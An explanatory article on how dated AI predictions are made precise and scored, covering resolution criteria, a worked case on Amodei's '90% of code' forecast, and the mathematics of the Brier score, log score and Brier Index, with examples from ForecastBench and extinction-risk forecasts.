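# Dated AI predictions: how they are scored, and what being wrong costs the people who make them

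## What a dated prediction commits its author to

A dated prediction is a public statement that a given event will happen, or has a stated probability of happening, by a given time. People make many such predictions about artificial intelligence. Company heads say when their systems will match Nobel laureates, and researchers publish the year by which they expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do). Other people, some just as worried or as hopeful, decline to name a year.

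The clearest dated predictions come from tournaments and surveys, where everyone answers the same questions, written by an organiser. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares people and AI systems this way. A count of correct answers would mean little there, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, because anyone can score 100% on easy questions such as whether the sun will rise. The forecasting group Sage ran a survey of predictions for the end of 2025, with questions on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), risk levels, revenue and public attention. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence filled it in during December 2024 and later checked the answers. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition includes the grades. Other predictions come from essays, interviews, company statements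 and wagers, and are usually worded more loosely.

### The four parts of a scorable prediction

Scoring a prediction requires an event, a deadline, a probability and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened. Many public statements about AI lack at least one of these.

Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The deadline is clear enough, but "smarter" doesn't specify which tasks count. A system can outdo every human at one task and fail at another that a child finds easy. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly list of forecasts with verdicts, rates the prediction "mostly false" and notes that such uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

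A missing deadline is worse, because then nothing can ever count against the claim. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasting group affirms that people will eventually build AGI and might do so soon. No observation on any particular day could contradict that. (The group does give dates and probabilities elsewhere in the same piece.)

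When a forecast doesn't include a probability, readers fill one in. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt tried to make a forecast by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, precise enough to test. Some of the company's statements used phrases like "we expect", which suggest better than even odds. Others used "could", which might mean one chance in four. Greenblatt settled on 50% for the sake of argument, but that figure did not come from Anthropic.

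When a prediction doesn't say how it will be judged, whoever grades it later has to choose the criterion. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this "Missed" because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Headcount is a fair test of Hinton's advice about training, but it doesn't measure whether software reads scans better than radiologists do, which was his prediction. The Ledger chose its criterion afterwards, and a grader who compared diagnostic accuracy might have reached a different verdict.

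Criteria can also change while a question is open. On Manifold, a site where people trade play money on forecasts, one user posted *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025), a question about coding ability. Under a later clarification, "yes" required an AI agent able to replace any developer in all of their technical work, including design and monitoring. That is much harder than winning coding contests, so anyone who had traded with contests in mind was now betting on a different question.

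### Forecasts, scenarios, goals and bets

Taylor's list includes a prediction from the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser: "Full working days of autonomous work by mid-2026". This is a point date, which gives one event and one time but no probability. Taken literally, it commits him to certainty, which he may well not have meant. A probability by a date is more informative. Andrew Critch, also on the list, gave 75% to AGI by the end of 2028, and defined AGI by its ability to replace people in most jobs (weighted by power) for less than a human costs. He also gave probabilities for other years. Enough of these make up a timeline, which is a probability distribution over when the milestone will arrive.

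A scenario describes one way events could go. Each added detail lowers the chance that all of it comes true, so a scenario can be worth reading even if it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a year in its title, but the group says it was never confident of that year.

Goals often look like forecasts. In *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Jacobs describes internal targets at Meta that called for 65% of engineers on some teams to use AI to write more than 75% of their committed code in the first half of 2026. A manager can sensibly set such a target while thinking it has a one-in-three chance of being met. Missing it may reflect badly on the plan or the team, but it doesn't show that anyone made a bad forecast.

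A bet adds a stake to a prediction, and the odds indicate something about what the bettor believes. Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would be able to produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, at a cost of $100,000 or less per paper. The odds were three to one in Besiroglu's favour. If that means winning three dollars for each dollar risked, the bet breaks even at a probability of 25%, so taking it shows only that Besiroglu thought the chance was higher than that. Bettors also tend to care about how a bet will be resolved. In another wager on Taylor's list, $1,000 depends on whether Litt says, at the end of 2030, that AI has produced any interesting mathematics. "Interesting" is a very vague criterion, but both sides have agreed that Litt's opinion decides.

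### Mode, median and what a single outcome can show

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster writes down this invented timeline for some milestone:

| Year | Chance it arrives in this period | Chance it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 16% | 22% |
| 2028 | 12% | 34% |
| 2029 | 10% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% (5% a year) | 77% |
| Later or never | 23% | |

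The mode, the single likeliest year, is 2027. The median, the point at which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2030. Both come from the same set of beliefs. A headline reading "expert predicts 2027" would be accurate about the mode and badly misleading about the expert, who thinks there is a 78% chance that 2027 will end without the milestone. The two figures differ because the distribution has a long tail on one side: arrival can slip by decades but cannot come before today. (The average date is no way out. A forecaster who gives any weight at all to "never" does not have one.)

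If 2027 passes without the predicted event, the forecaster removes the first two rows and rescales the rest, which moves the median to 2032. The evidence and reasoning are otherwise unchanged, so a later median is not by itself an admission of error.

Newspapers have mixed up these figures. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared its old mode with a newer result calculated from median settings, as if the two measured the same thing. A comparison of medians still shows a delay. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gave 2028 as his median for AGI. In January 2026 he gave December 2030, which is about two and a half years later if "2028" means the middle of that year.

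A related mistake is to treat a low probability as a prediction that the event will happen. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen, so if it doesn't, that hardly counts against them. Nor would its happening prove them wrong, since about one in ten such events should occur. Taylor's list includes a 60% forecast by Aidan McLau that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. The one-word verdict, "False", is right about the event but omits the 40% chance McLau had given to this result.

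When two people disagree, a single outcome still gives some evidence about whose forecasts to trust. If one gave an event an 80% chance and the other 40%, and it happens, the first gave twice as much probability to what occurred, which statisticians call one bit of evidence. Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally trustworthy would now favor the first by odds of two to one. Because this is weak evidence, scoring methods such as the Brier score, the squared gap between probability and outcome, average over many questions.

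### A worked case: 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a question about jobs at a public event. In the transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he describes a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and says, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He adds that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of the code.

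The deadline is clear, since the six months ended on 10 September 2025. Amodei gave no probability, although earlier in the same conversation he had put "70 or 80 percent" on a different forecast, that AI would match Nobel laureates across many fields within about two to four years. He also gave no resolution criteria, and "the code" could mean several things. Within days, Fortune (2025) chose one meaning, reporting that AI would write 90% of "all the code produced". In a caption in the same article, it dropped the hedge from his twelve-month remark and stated that AI would be writing all code.

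If the prediction meant all code everywhere, it failed by a wide margin. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a trained classifier on 80 million code contributions and estimated that AI wrote about 30% of Python functions by US developers in December 2024. To reach 90%, the worldwide share would have had to roughly triple in nine months. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers in May to July 2026 (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026), and Cross (2026) gives the resulting share as 47% in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*. The survey figures are developers' own estimates, and according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), the true share across the industry remains unmeasured. Still, neither estimate is close to 90%. When The Information put the question to Claude itself just after the six months ended,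 the answer began with an F. The AI Forecast Ledger also lists the prediction as missed.

On a more charitable reading, "the code" means code at Anthropic. Greenblatt used this reading in October 2025, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, and still judged the prediction probably false. Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into a shared codebase. The share would be closer to 90% if it included all code that was at all useful, even scripts that someone runs once and deletes.

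The same difference in counting explains later figures that seem to conflict. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* reported that Anthropic's finance chief put the share at "90%-plus" in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more than 80% for May 2026, and according to a footnote, the higher estimates from the company's leaders include scripts and experimental code. The lower figure covers only lines merged to production and probably undercounts Claude's part. So by the count of merged lines, the company was clearly late and may still have been below 90% fourteen months after the prediction.

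Amodei has defended a third reading, that the prediction came true in some places. In October 2025 he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with; when his interviewer pressed him, he said it held on many teams but not uniformly. In February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he restated the forecast as one about lines of code and said it had come true "at least at some places". This is the only reading on which the prediction clearly succeeded, but it is a weak claim, because some team might have passed 90% before he made the prediction.

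Taylor judges the prediction "False in the relevant sense" because a count of lines of code is not a relevant measure. This objection fits the context, since Amodei was talking about jobs. But Taylor does not offer another measure, so readers cannot check the verdict.

The miss should count against the forecaster to the extent that he gave it a lower probability than a sceptic did. Greenblatt takes "three to six months" to imply a median of about four and a half months, and so perhaps a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months. That leaves a 35% chance of a miss. A sceptic who gave the prediction a 25% chance would have put the chance of a miss at 75%, a little over twice as high. Greenblatt likewise estimates that a doubter earned a little over one bit of credit, where one bit corresponds to a factor of two.

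Two strangers could have resolved the prediction alike if it had read something like this:

> Will AI models write at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic merges into its production codebase in the 30 days ending on 10 September 2025?

- A line counts as AI-written if a model produced it and nobody rewrote it before the merge. Accepted autocomplete suggestions count.
- Unmerged scripts, training data and files that ordinary software generates automatically stay out of both totals.
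- The figure comes from an Anthropic document that states its method and appears by the end of 2025. Failing that, a judge agreed in advance decides on the public evidence, and declares the question void if the evidence is too thin.

The forecaster then writes a probability beside the question, such as 65%. The last rule matters because a question that resolved to "no" whenever Anthropic didn't publish a figure would partly measure the company's willingness to publish. Anthropic didn't publish its documented figure until June 2026, so the judge would probably have had to rely on outside estimates like Greenblatt's, and would have answered no.

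This version covers less than the audience wanted to know. Greenblatt guesses that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, and Amodei himself told Patel that this is "a very weak criterion". He then listed stronger ones, in increasing order: AI writes all the code, AI does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, AI does all of today's tasks, and demand for engineers falls by 90%. Each could be a separate question with its own deadline and probability.

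## How the Brier score works and why it rewards honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

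For a set of N questions, the score is the average:

> Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (forecast − outcome)²

If Amodei's prediction about AI-written code counts as a failed 65% forecast, it scores 0.42, while a sceptic's 25% scores 0.06.

### Brier's weather forecasts

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. Under an arbitrary grading system, a forecaster could either ignore the grades or "hedge" by announcing whatever would score well instead of what he expected. Brier wanted a method that gave forecasters no reason to hedge. His colleagues had already tried the score for several months on forecasts of rain over six-hour periods, and some were disillusioned to learn how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

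Brier's formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a 70% forecast of rain is also scored as a 30% forecast of no rain. With two outcomes, the squared errors are always equal, so the total is exactly double the score from the yes/no formula and runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On the 0-to-1 scale, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21, both better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% every time.

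Both versions are still in use. The public forecasting site GJ Open gives a correct 70% forecast a score of 0.18, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, while the simpler formula gives 0.09. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* recommends the simpler formula when every question is yes/no. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, the mathematician MacKay (2025) halves Brier's figure and puts a minus sign in front, so higher is better. A published score of 0.2 could therefore be fairly ordinary or very good, and readers need to check which formula produced it. The examples below use the 0-to-1 scale.

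Brier's longer formula is still needed for questions with more than two possible answers, such as the year an AI milestone will arrive. But it ignores the order of the answers, so a forecaster who was sure of 2028 gets the same score whether the milestone arrives in 2029 or 2039. For questions with ordered answers, GJ Open uses a modified rule that gives credit for near misses.

### Why the honest report scores best

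A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Under the standard definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), it is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Brier argued that his score had this property. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit a 1956 paper by McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea.

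The proof needs only school algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and reports q. The forecaster expects a score of (1 − q)² with probability p, and a score of q² with probability 1 − p. The expected score is therefore

> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out gives p − 2pq + pq² + q² − pq². The two pq² terms cancel, which leaves q² − 2pq + p. Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

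> (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), because it doesn't contain q. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so reporting any probability other than p makes the expected score worse.

Without the squaring, the score would reward exaggeration. It would be the absolute error, which is the distance between forecast and outcome. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected absolute error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals p + q(1 − 2p). For someone who believes 70%, that is 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling as q rises, so the best report is 100%.

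| Report by someone who believes 70% | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | **0.30** |

Anyone who thinks the probability is below 50% should likewise report 0%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but if a forecast's score is the probability it gave to the correct answer (one minus the absolute error), a report of 5% scores 0.80 on average and the honest report only 0.72. Under this rule, a forecaster who thinks AGI by 2030 has a 51% chance and another who thinks it has a 99% chance would both publish 100%.

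Squaring the error discourages exaggeration because the benefit of exaggerating shrinks as the forecast approaches certainty, while the penalty for being wrong grows. At 70%, raising the forecast by one percentage point improves the score by about 0.006 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.014 if it doesn't. For someone who believes the probability is 70%, the expected gain (0.7 × 0.006) and the expected loss (0.3 × 0.014) are both about 0.0042, so they have no reason to move the forecast in either direction.

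The expected score in this proof depends on the forecaster's belief, which may be wrong. Honesty gives the best score the forecaster can expect, but not necessarily a good one. If p is instead the real frequency of the event, the same algebra shows that forecasting that frequency gives the best expected score. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, describes two people who forecast the same long series of events. Alice believes the right probability and Babur a wrong one, so in the long run Alice gets the better score under any strictly proper rule.

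For the Brier score to reward honesty, forecasters must also care about their average score itself. MacKay points out that a weather forecaster's bonus must be proportional to the score, because a bonus for passing a threshold, or a prize only for the winner, would again give the forecaster a reason to exaggerate.

Averaging scores over time can also reward dishonest forecasts, particularly for dated predictions. The question "Will this happen by a given date?" can resolve early only as "yes". Suppose a website scores the current forecast every day and averages the scores over the days the question was open. A forecaster on a two-month question thinks there is a 30% chance that the event happens at the end of the first month, and no chance of it afterwards. The first month makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only half if it doesn't. In the forecaster's expected score for that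 month, "yes" therefore has a weight of 0.3 and "no" has a weight of 0.35 (half of 0.7). The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0.3/0.65, or 46%, in the first month instead of the 30% they believe.

Metaculus avoids the incentive to overstate because it counts each day between an early resolution and the planned closing date as a score of zero. GJ Open averages daily Brier scores over the days when the forecaster had an active forecast, so the incentive remains.

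### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A forecaster with a poor Brier score may want to know what went wrong. Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

> Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. (Meteorologists usually call the parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty.) Here are ten invented questions about AI, with the forecasts limited to 80% and 20% to keep the sums short:

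| Question | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 2 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 3 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 4 | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| 5 | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| 6 | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| 7 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 8 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 9 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 10 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| **Average** | | **4 of 10** | **0.22** |

Four of the ten events happened, so the base rate is 40%. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, or 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Someone who forecast 40% every time would also get a Brier score of 0.24.

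Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Events given 80% happened 60% of the time, so their squared gap is 0.2² = 0.04. Events given 20% happened 20% of the time, so their gap is zero. The two groups are the same size, so the miscalibration is the simple average of 0.04 and 0, which is 0.02.

Discrimination measures how far the frequency in each group is from the base rate. The frequencies of 60% and 20% are each 0.2 away from the base rate of 40%, so the average squared gap is 0.04. The three parts combine to give the Brier score: 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

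Siegert shows that the parts are also differences between scores. If the forecaster had said 60% wherever the table has 80%, the Brier score would have been 0.20. The improvement of 0.02 is the miscalibration, and the 0.04 between 0.20 and the base-rate score of 0.24 is the discrimination. A forecaster who learns that these 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time can correct the miscalibration by lowering them in future, and a reader can make the same correction. Zhu and Ebert note that no such statistical correction improves discrimination. If the events a forecaster calls likely happen no more often than those called unlikely, changing the probabilities won't help tell them apart, and the forecaster needs better information.

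Five questions per group are far too few to judge calibration. If question 4 had gone the other way, the 80% group would have been perfectly calibrated. Kolassa's tutorial, *The Brier score and its decomposition*, uses 64 forecasts at five levels from 0% to 100%, which score 0.199 overall. Uncertainty adds 0.249 to that score, discrimination subtracts 0.061, and miscalibration adds only 0.012, so the forecaster has little to gain from recalibrating.

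The split works best when all the questions are of one kind, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, studied a tournament whose questions ranged from elections to the spread of disease. In such a mix, the base rate of "yes" has no clear meaning because it depends on how the organisers happened to word each question. If question 6 in the table had asked whether a company would *fail* to release a model, rather than release one, the same forecaster would have said 80% instead of 20%, and the answer would have been "no". The Brier score would still be 0.22, but miscalibration would rise from 0.02 to 0.07, discrimination would rise from 0.04 to 0.06, and uncertainty would drop to 0.21. Sets of AI questions usually mix benchmarks, revenue, laws and accidents, so how well calibrated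 someone appears on them depends partly on the wording. To correct for this, Merkle and Hartman repeat the calculation over many ways of grouping the answers and average the results.

### Skill scores and different sets of questions

Whether 0.22 is a good score depends on what an unskilled forecaster would have got on the same questions. The Brier skill score makes that comparison:

> Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

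A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number. Against a constant forecast of 40%, the forecaster in the table has a skill score of 1 − 0.22/0.24, or 0.08. Brier's ten rain forecasts do much better, at 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55. (The doubling makes no difference here because it cancels.)

The base rate in both examples comes from the outcomes themselves, so nobody knew it in advance. Brier was aware of this and suggested using past climate records. With a long-run rate of 20%, the constant forecast in his example would have scored 0.44 instead of 0.42. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that if the base rate comes from earlier data, the skill score is proper, like the Brier score, because the reference is a fixed number. If the base rate comes from the same outcomes,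 the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample.

A constant rate is also too easy to beat when the quantity follows a trend. Siegert scored forecasts of European summer temperatures, which have been rising, using a measure related to the Brier score but designed for continuous quantities. Forecasts based on the long-run distribution of temperatures had an error of 0.22, while a simple model based on the previous summer had 0.18. AI benchmark results rise much faster than temperatures. A forecaster who beats their historical average may only have extended the trend, so a fair reference forecast would extend it too.

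Raw Brier scores are no use for comparing people who answered different questions. The proof of properness shows that even a forecaster who knows the true probability p expects a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.0475 for a 5% chance. Someone who says 15% for events with a true chance of 5% overestimates the chance threefold but still expects 0.0575, less than a quarter of the score of someone who judges even chances perfectly. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* describes how a rival to Metaculus could get better scores without better forecasters by taking a question such as whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030 and changing the year to 2020. Forecasters who choose their own questions can also improve their scores by choosing easy ones.

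A skill score only partly solves this. MacKay compares a place where it rains on half of all days with one where it rains on a tenth of them. Always forecasting the base rate gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 in the first place and 0.09 in the second. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score in either place, but because the skill score divides by the base-rate score, the same error lowers skill by 0.04 in the wet place and 0.11 in the dry one. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events.

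ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who proved very accurate in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, and the AI systems have since answered others, so the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that in the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison is still partly an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, but the institute itself says that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

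Even when two people answer the same questions, luck can easily hide a difference in skill. MacKay considers a forecaster who says 60% whenever the true chance is 50%. The error adds only 0.01 per question to the score on average, while chance moves the score on a single question by about 0.1. This forecaster has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won a departmental tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, finishing 0.002 ahead of a colleague who had been copying the bookmakers, and attributes the win to luck. MacKay's rule of thumb is that, for forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by ten percentage points, a gap of 0.02 over 100 questions begins to suggest a real difference in skill. The State of AI Report makes about ten predictions a year, so it needs a decade to reach 100.

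### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, or log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With this sign, lower is better. Like the Brier score, it is proper. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is p and reports q, the expected score is −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is zero when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which holds only at q = p, where the expected score is lowest.

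The two rules differ most over confident errors. Here is what a single forecast costs when the event doesn't happen:

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

If someone forecasts 99% and is wrong, a forecast of 99.9% would have worsened their Brier score very little. It would have worsened their log score by 2.3, as much as the whole penalty for a failed 90% forecast. If the event does happen, going from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009.

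Whether an infinite penalty is sensible depends on the purpose of the scoring. Two of the eight events that Kolassa's imaginary forecaster called impossible took place. The forecaster's Brier score of 0.199 is still better than the 0.249 earned by forecasting the base rate, but the log score is infinite and no later success can lower it. MacKay defends this penalty by comparing the forecaster to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and has nothing left to bet. Metaculus, which uses log scores, avoids infinities by limiting yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. It chose the log score over the Brier score because the log score is more sensitive below 10% and above 90%, where many of the events it cares about lie.

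The Brier and log scores are both proper, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score under either rule. But the two rules can rank a pair of wrong reports differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that even unlimited data won't remove the disagreement. Suppose 90% of a large set of events happen, and one forecaster says 99% every time while another says 75%. Lower scores are better under both rules. The overconfident forecaster does better on the Brier score, with 0.098 against 0.113, but the cautious one does better on the log score, with 0.40 against 0.47. Anyone choosing between the rules has to judge how much harm a confident error would do, which can't be settled mathematically.

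With three or more possible answers, a forecast can get a better Brier score than another even though it gave less probability to what happened, which is impossible with the log score. In MacKay's example, Brazil wins a football match. One person had given a win, a draw and a loss 55%, 45% and 0%, while another had given them 50%, 30% and 20%. The second forecast gets the better Brier score because it spread the remaining probability more evenly. The same can happen with an AI timeline divided into several periods.

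### The Brier Index

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, describe a more practical problem. When they wrote, superforecasters led ForecastBench with a Brier score of 0.086, and the best AI systems had 0.103. Few readers can tell whether 0.086 is impressive or whether a gap of 0.017 is large, since the units are squared probabilities. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute switched its leaderboard to the Brier Index:

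> Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On this index, perfect foresight gives 100%, a constant forecast of 50% gives 50%, and complete confidence in the wrong answer every time gives 0%. Higher is better, as most people expect of a score. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 became 70.6%, and the AI systems' 0.103 became 67.9%. Someone would get an index of 70.6% by saying 70.6% for every event that happened and 29.4% for every one that didn't. The index is not the share of forecasts that were right, since a person who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but has an index of 51%.

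The gap of 2.7 points is also easier to put in context, because the best AI systems had gained 2.4 points over the previous year. The change of scale doesn't affect the ranking, but it does change the shape of any trend. When the institute fitted a straight line to the AI results, taking the square root was enough to move the projected date for AI to match superforecasters from March to May 2027. Both dates had wide margins of error, and AI reached that level sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

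Kučinskas and colleagues say that the index is strictly proper, like the Brier score, because a better Brier score always means a better index. A reader correctly questioned this in a comment under the post. On a single question, the index's square root undoes the Brier score's squaring and leaves the absolute error. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can then expect an index of 58% by reporting that honestly and 70% by reporting 100%. With two independent questions of this kind, exaggerating still gives the higher expected index, about 61% against 56%. With a great many questions, the average Brier score hardly varies by chance, and honest reporting gives the higher index, about 54% against 45%. ForecastBench has hundreds of questions in each round, so its forecasters have almost nothing to gain from exaggerating, but the index is a bad way to grade one prediction or a list of five.

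Readers also cannot safely compare ForecastBench's published index across dates. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on questions taken from prediction markets fell from 80.3% to 75.6%, although they had made no forecasts since July 2024. Dominus traced the drop to the difficulty adjustment. The institute subtracts the market's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's, and by this measure the superforecasters stayed at −0.0173, slightly better than the market. To compute the index, it then adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions resolved so far and takes the square root. That average rose by 37% as harder questions came in, which lowered the superforecasters' index.

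## Scoring predictions of very unlikely events

Some of the most serious AI predictions involve small probabilities, such as a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A forecast of 3% is ten times as high as one of 0.3%, and that difference could matter a great deal to a government deciding what to spend on prevention. But if the event doesn't happen, the two forecasts' Brier scores will differ by less than 0.001.

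### Why small probabilities get almost the same Brier score

Suppose each event in a large set has a 1% chance of happening. Forecasters can expect these scores for different reports, with lower scores better under both rules:

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0100 | 0.070 |
| 1% | **0.0099** | **0.056** |
| 2% | 0.0100 | 0.059 |
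| 5% | 0.0115 | 0.081 |

Under the Brier score, as under any strictly proper rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. But when that probability is 1%, saying 0% or 2% worsens the expected score by only 0.0001. The expected score worsens by the square of the error, so saying 0% instead of 1% has the same effect as saying 50% instead of 51%.

Overestimating a small risk can therefore earn a worse Brier score than ignoring it. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event with a one-in-ten chance. A forecast of 25% is too high but conveys the right general idea, while a forecast of 0% is wrong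 whenever the event happens, about one time in ten. Yet 0% has the better expected score, because its squared error from the true probability is 0.01, compared with 0.0225 for 25%. Likewise, 0% scores better on average than one in 400 when the true probability is one in 1,000. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the score, though he admits that his argument appeals to intuition.

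In a mixed set of questions, rare events barely affect the overall Brier score. If half the questions have a 40% chance of "yes" and half have a 60% chance, a forecaster who can tell which are which expects a score of 0.24, which is 0.01 better than saying 50% every time. On events with a 1% chance, saying 1% every time already has an expected score of 0.0099, so even perfect foresight would improve the score by only 0.0099, slightly less than the improvement in the first case. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the Brier score overemphasizes questions with high base rates when researchers use it to test AI forecasters.

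Under the log score, a forecaster who always says 0% has a perfect score until one of the events happens, and an infinitely bad score after that. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In the other 37% of cases, the forecaster who always said 0% finishes ahead of one who honestly said 1% under both rules.

### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

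In the 2022 tournament announced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If humanity survives, the Brier scores will be 0.03² = 0.0009 for the experts' figure and 0.0038² = 0.000014 for the superforecasters'. Both are very close to 0, the best possible score, which a forecast of 0% would receive.

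Survival would be very weak evidence about which figure was right, because both groups thought it very likely. The experts put its probability at 97% and the superforecasters at 99.62%, a ratio of 1.027. Someone who had trusted the two figures equally would raise the superforecasters' chance of being right from 50% to 50.7%.

To learn more, one would need many questions of the same kind. Imagine a series of independent questions on which the experts always say 3%, the superforecasters always say 0.38%, and the true chance is 3%. In this table, the gap is the experts' score minus the superforecasters', so a negative gap favours the experts:

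| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Gap if extinction doesn't happen | +0.000886 | +0.0267 |
| Gap if it happens | −0.0515 | −2.066 |
| Expected gap per question | −0.000686 | −0.0361 |
| Standard deviation per question | 0.00894 | 0.357 |
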